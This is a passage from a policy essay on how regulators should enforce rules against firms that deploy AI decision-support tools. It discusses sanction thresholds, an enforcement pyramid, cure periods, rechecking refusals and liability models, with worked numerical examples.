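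The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for inferring a deployer's intent. A patient may complain in the seventh month, and a warning followed by a second check could take a year. Uber's drivers first complained in 2020 about conduct that had begun in 2018. Keeping logs for two or three years would cover most such cases, but longer storage has its own risks. Deutsche Wohnen, for example, was fined for keeping personal data it no longer needed. Logging a case number instead of the whole file would reduce this risk.

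Detailed logs can also discourage reviewers from challenging an algorithm. The Dutch paper warns that monitoring can have this effect, and the Polish clerks knew that the system recorded every correction. Deployers should therefore record agreements as carefully as overrides. Regulators should use the data to judge the deployer, and individual reviewers only if they acted dishonestly.

### How sure to be before a severe sanction

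The 257 deployers in the example that had short reviews and ignored a warning include 72 evaders. If the regulator banned all 257 from using AI on the ground that they were evaders, it would be wrong about 185 of them, or 72%. How many such mistakes are acceptable depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let W be the harm of imposing the sanction on a deployer that does not deserve it, and M the harm of sparing one that does. A sanction does more good than harm on average only if the probability that the deployer deserves it is above

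W ÷ (W + M)

If wrongly sanctioning a deployer is as harmful as wrongly failing to sanction it, the threshold for a sanction is 50%. If a wrongful sanction is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90%. The regulator has to judge this ratio, which should be higher for sanctions that are more severe or harder to reverse. A temporary order that the regulator can lift next month may need little more than an even chance, while permanent loss of permission to operate should need something like 90%.

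W includes the cost to the firm and the effects of any defiance that the penalty provokes. Braithwaite (2018) argues in *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence* that punishment often provokes defiance, and that in most circumstances this effect outweighs the deterrence. He was writing about crime generally, but a willing firm that receives an evader's penalty seems likely to become defiant. M includes the harm to patients or applicants while the deployer carries on, so M is lower if the regulator can protect them by other means, such as an outside review of every refusal.

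The regulator also has to be clear about which intent it is alleging. In the example, a deployer with both signals has only a 28% chance of being an evader, but an 82% chance of being either indifferent or an evader. That may be enough for a fine for ignoring the warning. To justify a sanction meant for evaders, the regulator needs evidence of another kind. Suppose its investigators find a message showing that a manager with authority chose the tool because it would refuse more claims. If they would find such a message at 1% of willing deployers, 5% of indifferent ones and 40% of evaders, the chance that this deployer is an evader rises to 79%, which is still short of 90%.

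These percentages are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, and a court would rightly want proof about the particular deployer. Regulators could improve the guesses by investigating a random sample of deployers in depth, whatever signals they showed, and counting how often each kind of deployer had short reviews or ignored a warning. They could check their severe sanctions in the same way. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses a rule of thumb for audits. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below some level, an auditor must check a number of cases equal to about three divided by that level and find no errors. A regulator that wanted to show that fewer than 5% of its severe sanctions fell on the wrong kind of deployer would have to re-examine about 60 of them and find no mistakes. Few regulators are likely to impose that many on AI deployers for many years.

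## Whether the pyramid fits deployers of AI decision support

A regulator will seldom be sure enough of a deployer's intent to justify a severe sanction. The enforcement pyramid may still be useful, and the argument for using it on deployers has five premises:

1. Deployers that break the rules differ in intent.
2. Regulators can tell them apart well enough.
3. Different responses to different deployers work better than one response for all.
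4. Deployers believe that the regulator would use its severest measures.
5. The harm that deployers do while the regulator tries persuasion is tolerable.

If all five hold, a regulator should begin with advice and escalate only when a deployer fails to respond.

### Telling deployers apart and responding differently

Deployers differ in intent. Somebody chose the age limits in iTutorGroup's software, while most of the employers the ICO contacted seem to have believed their managers were making the decisions. Nobody has measured how common each kind of deployer is, though. Starting with persuasion looks much better if nine in ten violators are honest than if half are.

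Regulators cannot tell evaders from other deployers very well. In the earlier illustration, only 28% of the deployers that had very short reviews and ignored a specific warning were evaders. But a regulator can use the pyramid without knowing a deployer's state of mind, as long as it can see whether the deployer fixed the fault. In the simulations of American polluters, escalating fines worked although the regulator never learned which plants faced expensive repairs. Checking for a fix is still hard with decision support, because a reviewer's signature looks the same whether or not they read the file. Planted errors and unannounced rechecks are the nearest equivalent to a pollution monitor, and without them a regulator would have to guess when to escalate.

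The evidence that varying the response works better is mixed, and it concerns firms' records more than their intent. The pollution simulations strongly favoured escalation, while van der Heijden's review of actual regulators was almost evenly split. A better reason to start gently with deployers is that it saves effort. In the earlier illustration, 820 deployers had very short reviews, and 563 of them changed after one specific letter. A regulator that fined all 820 would have to prove a case against each. Those response rates are guesses, and some of the 563 may have changed only for show, but a letter takes so little work that it would be worth sending even if far fewer responded.

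### Whether the top is credible

A regulator is unlikely to close a large health insurer, because the members would lose their cover, and the insurer knows this. A more believable last resort is to ban the insurer from using the AI software while letting it stay in business, as the FTC did with Rite Aid.

That threat weakens as a deployer comes to depend on its software. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and a person would need four minutes for each. Without the system, the deployer would need about 95 reviewers working seven hours a day. If it has kept only 20, an order to switch the system off would leave most applicants waiting, so the regulator might hesitate to issue one. Regulators could prevent this by requiring large deployers to plan how they would manage for a month without the software.

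A regulator's powers are also no use if it is unwilling to use them, as ASIC's dealings with the Australian banks showed. Deployers may nevertheless react before a regulator brings any cases. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies handle AI risks, reports that in many studies the expectation of regulation changed firms' behaviour before enforcement began. That expectation probably fades if no cases follow.

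### Sixty days of wrongful refusals

Suppose that 2% of the system's 10,000 daily decisions are wrongful refusals. A 60-day cure period, such as Texas and Colorado allow, then produces

10,000 × 0.02 × 60 = 12,000

wrongful refusals. If the fault had already run for a year, there would be another 73,000 from before the notice. Appeals would correct few of them. If 12% of the people refused during the cure period appealed, as in Medicare Advantage, and every one of them won, 10,560 refusals would still stand.

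That is hard to call tolerable, at least where a refusal means going home from hospital too early or missing a month's benefit. But the regulator can protect people while it continues to persuade the deployer. Suppose 1,500 of the daily decisions are refusals, including the 200 wrongful ones. The regulator could let the software keep approving requests and require people to recheck every refusal, with time to read the file. At four minutes each, this takes 100 hours a day, or about 15 reviewers. If they catch 80% of the wrongful refusals, they prevent 160 a day and miss 40. At $40 an hour, the rechecks cost $4,000 a day, or $25 for each wrongful refusal prevented.

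| From the day of the notice | Wrongful refusals in 60 days | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| The software runs unchanged | 12,000 | None |
| People recheck every refusal at once | 2,400 | 15 |
| The software runs, and people recheck all the refusals afterwards | 12,000, of which 9,600 are reversed late | 15, for a further 60 days |
| The software stops, and people make every decision | 6,000, if people wrongly refuse 1% | 95 |

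Suspending the system is the most expensive choice here and does less good than rechecking the refusals. It helps only if people make fewer mistakes than the software. If they also wrongly refused 2%, it would achieve nothing, so a regulator should ask for a sample of unaided decisions before ordering a suspension. Suspension makes more sense for a system that can do serious harm and that few people depend on.

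Reversing decisions later takes as much work as rechecking them straight away, and people wait up to two months longer for an answer. But later reversal is the only remedy for refusals made before the notice. The deployer can reduce the work by running the old files through the corrected software and giving reviewers only the refused cases that the software would now approve.

Some laws already treat protecting people separately from assigning blame. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that most of the AI Act's duties for deployers require only care, while the duty to stop using a system that seems dangerous is absolute. They also describe how Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 because it was including personal data in its answers without a lawful basis. OpenAI, the provider, made changes and restored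 the service about a month later.

So the premise about tolerable harm fails if the software runs unchanged during the cure period, and becomes plausible if people are protected from the day of the notice. Ayres and Braithwaite put a temporary shutdown near the top of the pyramid because closing a factory or nursing home is drastic. But for decision support, rechecking refusals or pausing the software can come near the base.

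### How a deployer differs from a factory

Software spreads mistakes faster than most machinery, but its mistakes are also easier to undo. A deployer with proper logs can find every person its system refused, whereas nobody can recover the benzene that leaked from the Texas refinery. A regulator can therefore expect more from a deployer's "cure" than from a factory's repair.

One provider's fault can also affect many deployers. If 40 insurers use the same tool and each makes 12,000 wrongful refusals during its cure period, the total is 480,000. The regulator would have sent 40 warnings to firms that cannot repair the model, when the provider might have repaired it for all of them with one update. According to Reed and colleagues, a deployer may not know of a risk in its own system because its suppliers keep the information confidential, because they do not know of the risk themselves, or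 because it arises only when parts from several suppliers work together. Reed and colleagues write mainly about AI that acts without human approval, but a deployer whose software only makes recommendations can be equally uninformed.

A shared fault does not excuse a deployer that carries on after a warning, because it can still recheck the refusals or stop using the tool. But a shared fault does affect what a regulator can infer about intent. If all 40 insurers start refusing more elderly patients in the same month, the provider's latest update is a more likely cause than 40 separate plans to save money. If only one does, the regulator should look at that insurer's thresholds and targets.

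British regulators are beginning to take account of shared suppliers. The Mills Review studied AI's long-term effects on retail finance for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial companies. It warns that shared dependence on AI creates risks that the supervision of individual firms does not cover, according to a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer. The FCA also warned in October 2026 about over-reliance on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026). Reed and colleagues expected the UK to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would bring them partly under financial regulation.

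Another difference is that people living near a factory may smell the smoke, but a rejected applicant often does not know that software was involved. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore start persuading very late, so random checks matter more for AI decision support than for factories.

Regulators also lack people who understand the systems. To judge a deployer's precautions, they need to know how its AI might behave, and after a failure they need to work out why it happened. Reed and colleagues argue that generative AI, which produces text, makes both tasks harder because its responses are unpredictable and nobody can reproduce them exactly. An ordinary scoring model is easier to investigate, since an investigator with the right version can run the same file again and get the same score. With generative AI, the investigator would have to submit the file many times and count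 how often the system gave each recommendation. This takes more patience than expertise, and the regulator could pay an outside tester to do it.

A deployer often answers to several regulators, which makes it risky to be frank with any one of them. Reed and colleagues give the example of a firm that finds bias through monitoring that the FCA requires. The finding could also be evidence that the firm breached the GDPR and the AI Act. An FCA supervisor can promise to be understanding, but not on behalf of the other regulators. Four British regulators, including the FCA and the ICO, coordinate through a joint forum. If they agreed on how to treat firms that report their own errors, persuasion would be more credible.

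The pyramid fits public bodies worst. A fine on a tax authority moves money from one part of the state to another, no regulator can forbid a benefits agency to pay benefits, and people cannot take their claims elsewhere. Reed and colleagues report that the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected of fraud. The tax authority argued that it had not broken discrimination law, because no person had decided to discriminate and the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this, holding that an organisation that uses such a system is responsible for the consequences, and a parliamentary inquiry agreed. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The top of the pyramid for a public body probably has to be political, though a regulator can still order it to stop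 using a system.

### A ladder for deployers

In *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, Lobel (2025) describes a range of tools for governing AI, from soft and collaborative to hard and adversarial, and urges regulators to consider the whole range. To use these tools as a pyramid, a regulator also needs rules for moving between them. The following ladder is one way to set those rules.

| Level | What the regulator does | What moves a deployer up |
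|---|---|---|
| 1. Guidance | Publishes examples of real and nominal review | A check or complaint reveals a breach |
| 2. Specific warning | Names the fault and requires a reply within two weeks | No reply, or no repair by the deadline |
| 3. Undertaking | Accepts a binding plan and has an outsider plant errors to test it | The reviewers fail the test a second time |
| 4. Fine | Fines the deployer, with more for each repeat | The fault continues |
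| 5. Ban on the system | Forbids the software until the deployer passes a test | The deployer evades the ban or hides evidence |
| 6. Long ban | Forbids any such software for years, or withdraws a licence; refers dishonest managers to prosecutors | |

From the second level onwards, the deployer would have to recheck refusals, preserve its logs and reopen past cases, whatever its intent.

Britain already has the pyramid's lowest level in place for financial firms. On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor uses of AI, drawn from supervision, contact with industry, and schemes in which firms test AI with the regulator's help (FCA, *AI in financial services*, 2026). The examples cover governance, operational resilience and the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones (LawFuel, *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI*, 2026). They apply existing rules,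 since the FCA does not plan to write special ones for AI. In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for AI agents, which can act on their own, and addressed technology providers as well as financial firms.

Guidance of this kind has two uses on the ladder, helping willing firms and making ignorance a weaker excuse for the others. Both depend on how specific it is. The lawyer David Rundle complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the FCA's findings shed little light on what it expects. Some firms prefer it that way. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, an industry body's submission, reports that some of its members wanted non-binding examples, while others insisted that any clarification must not become rules. But an example precise enough to remove the excuse of ignorance will inevitably work a little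 like a rule. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) predicted, before the FCA published its examples, that they would influence the questions supervisors ask.

The FCA may soon move to the next level of the pyramid. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. Sending each firm a specific letter would be quicker than opening 200 investigations, and the replies would show where to investigate.

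A fixed 60-day deadline suits a firm that refuses two people a day by mistake, but not one that refuses 200. The deadline could depend instead on the harm:

deadline in days = further wrongful refusals the regulator will accept ÷ wrongful refusals per day

If the regulator will accept 1,000 more wrongful refusals, the large deployer in the example gets a deadline of five days. If it rechecks its refusals from the start, so that only 40 wrongful ones a day get through, it gets 25 days. Deployers would thus gain time by protecting people. The formula would give the small firm 500 days, so the regulator should cap the deadline at 60. The 1,000 limit is a political judgement, and it should be much lower where a refusal endangers someone's health.

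The regulator needs only a rough error rate for this. One person can reread 100 refusals in a day at four minutes each. If 13 are wrong, the true share is probably between 7% and 21%. For the large deployer, that means about 110 to 320 wrongful refusals a day and a deadline of three to nine days.

Sometimes the regulator should skip levels. If a deployer ignored an earlier warning about the same fault from a regulator, a court or the provider, the regulator should start with a fine, because the deployer would learn nothing new from another warning. Clear evidence that managers planned the violation or hid it would justify starting at a ban. Grave danger to people justifies an immediate ban on the system to protect them, without any finding about intent. The ICO's enforcement policy, as Reed and colleagues quote it, also allows the ICO to use its "most significant powers immediately" in serious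 or high-risk cases where the public needs protection. If several deployers show the same fault, the regulator should go to the provider first.

The pyramid also needs rules for moving deployers back down. A deployer that passes two unannounced tests could return to the first level, with its record kept on file. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) reports that the FCA lets small firms track fewer indicators if they can show how they find and deal with harm to customers. The same allowance would work in the pyramid, provided that it reduced paperwork but not rechecking.

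### Liability without intent, regulation by risk, and due diligence

A simpler system would make deployers pay for every wrongful refusal, whatever their state of mind. Suppose a lender owes $500 to each person it wrongly refuses. Rechecking its refusals costs $4,000 a day and prevents 160 wrongful ones, which would have cost $80,000 in compensation if everyone claimed. The lender therefore has a financial reason to recheck without a regulator telling it to. It also gains nothing by staying ignorant of its errors, whereas it might if the penalty depended on intent.

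But this works only if people claim. If fewer than 5% do, the lender pays less than $4,000 a day in compensation and saves money by not checking. An insurer is harder to deter, because each wrongful refusal also saves it the price of the treatment. If it saves $500 per refusal and repays $500 when caught, it still gains unless it is caught every time. Liability without intent may also be unfair to a deployer that could not have known about its provider's fault. Reed and colleagues note that the law does not normally make people absolutely liable for their agents and machines. Liability normally depends on what they could have foreseen and what precautions they took.

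Regulation by risk starts from the opposite point, with the regulator classifying activities before anything goes wrong. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when the government wanted to direct scarce resources to the worst dangers and relieve other firms of rules. Following Black and Baldwin, Fry lists five tasks for the regulator: deciding who or what is at risk, deciding how much risk is acceptable, assessing the risks, sorting them into categories, and matching its resources to the categories. The AI Act works this way, banning some uses, imposing strict duties on others, and leaving most nearly unregulated.

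Regulation by risk is a good way to decide whom to inspect. A regulator with one inspector should normally visit a deployer that makes 10,000 decisions a day before one that makes 100. But this approach gives the inspector no way to decide what to do about a fault. Fry uses the Australian regulator for the soundness of banks as an example of regulation by risk, and Hayne criticised that regulator for never going to court. Risk categories can also miss dangerous uses. The AI Act's categories, for example, may not cover a private insurer's tool for ending care.

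Fry also objects that the probability and severity of some AI harms are impossible to calculate, so calling them "risks" gives false precision. Fry adds that decisions about which risks count reflect whose interests matter to the people deciding, and can exclude marginalised groups. Fry suggests combining risk-based regulation with responsive regulation and several kinds of instrument, which is probably right. A regulator could use risk to decide where to look, then use the deployer's response to decide what to do next.

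Outcome-based rules, such as the GDPR and the FCA's principles, require a firm to achieve a result, such as fair treatment of customers, and in theory the reason for failure does not matter. Reed and colleagues argue that in practice regulators soften these duties. If a firm followed their guidance, many regulators require it only to put things right for the future. Regulators also expect firms to manage risk through internal controls, and since no controls prevent every failure, a harsh penalty for an isolated failure is hard to justify. The result is a duty of "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but not absolute.

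This standard is attractive for regulating deployers because a regulator can examine precautions much more easily than motives. A single wrongful refusal would not be a violation, but 200 a day with nobody checking would. The regulator would still have to judge something close to carelessness, so intent would still matter to some extent. The standard also encourages paperwork. The review of industry practice warns of "symbolic compliance", in which firms adopt governance structures and documents that satisfy the regulator without changing what they do. The calculating insurer would be good at this unless the regulator tested the insurer's reviewers with planted errors.

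### Harm for the remedy, intent for the punishment

Regulators could combine these approaches by basing the remedy on the harm and the punishment on intent, which a single fine often mixes. The deployer would have to fix the fault, reopen the affected decisions and compensate people, whatever its intent. Punishment would cover any payment beyond compensation, any ban that lasts after the fault is fixed, and any prosecution. The CashCall case came close to this, since the penalty depended on the lender's state of mind but the order to repay borrowers did not.

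Each of the three insurers owes $6 million for 12,000 wrongful refusals that cost patients $500 each. The mistaken insurer pays only that. The indifferent one also pays a fine for ignoring the warning signs. Repayment alone would not deter the calculating insurer. If it saved $6 million and had a 25% chance of being caught, it would expect to repay $1.5 million and keep $4.5 million. To remove the expected gain, the total would have to be $24 million, so the regulator would need to add an $18 million punishment.

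The hybrid also reduces the advantage of not monitoring. A deployer that avoids monitoring may escape punishment, but it still owes the remedy, which grows each day it fails to notice the fault. If it found and promptly repaired its own errors, it would pay for the harm but face no punishment.

One objection is that a remedy can hurt as much as a punishment. Compensating 12,000 people might bankrupt a small firm that made an honest mistake with a tool it had bought. Paying in instalments would help, as would a right to recover part of the cost from the provider in proportion to its fault, but the risk of bankruptcy is not a reason to leave the victims unpaid. The line between protection and punishment is also unclear. A pause that ends when the deployer passes a test is protection, while a five-year ban like Rite Aid's seems to fall in between. Any measure a regulator imposes without proving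 fault should therefore come with a condition for lifting it.

Harm can be as difficult to prove as intent. Reviewers can establish that an insurer should have paid a claim, but if software wrongly rejects 5,000 applicants for 50 jobs, at most 50 of them missed out on a job, and nobody knows which. The employer could offer them all a fresh review for the next vacancies, and perhaps a small payment. A review cannot help a patient who died after being sent home too early. In such cases the remedy falls far short of the harm, so regulators have to rely more on punishment.

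The most serious practical objection is that regulators may collect only the remedy. Proving intent is expensive, and OSHA's inspectors and American judges in consumer-finance cases have both used the heaviest labels sparingly. If nobody ever proves intent, the calculating insurer in the example stays $4.5 million ahead on average. Regulators could reduce that gain by punishing repeated faults without proof of intent, as OSHA does, but an insurer caught for the first time after years of wrongful refusals would have no record of earlier faults.
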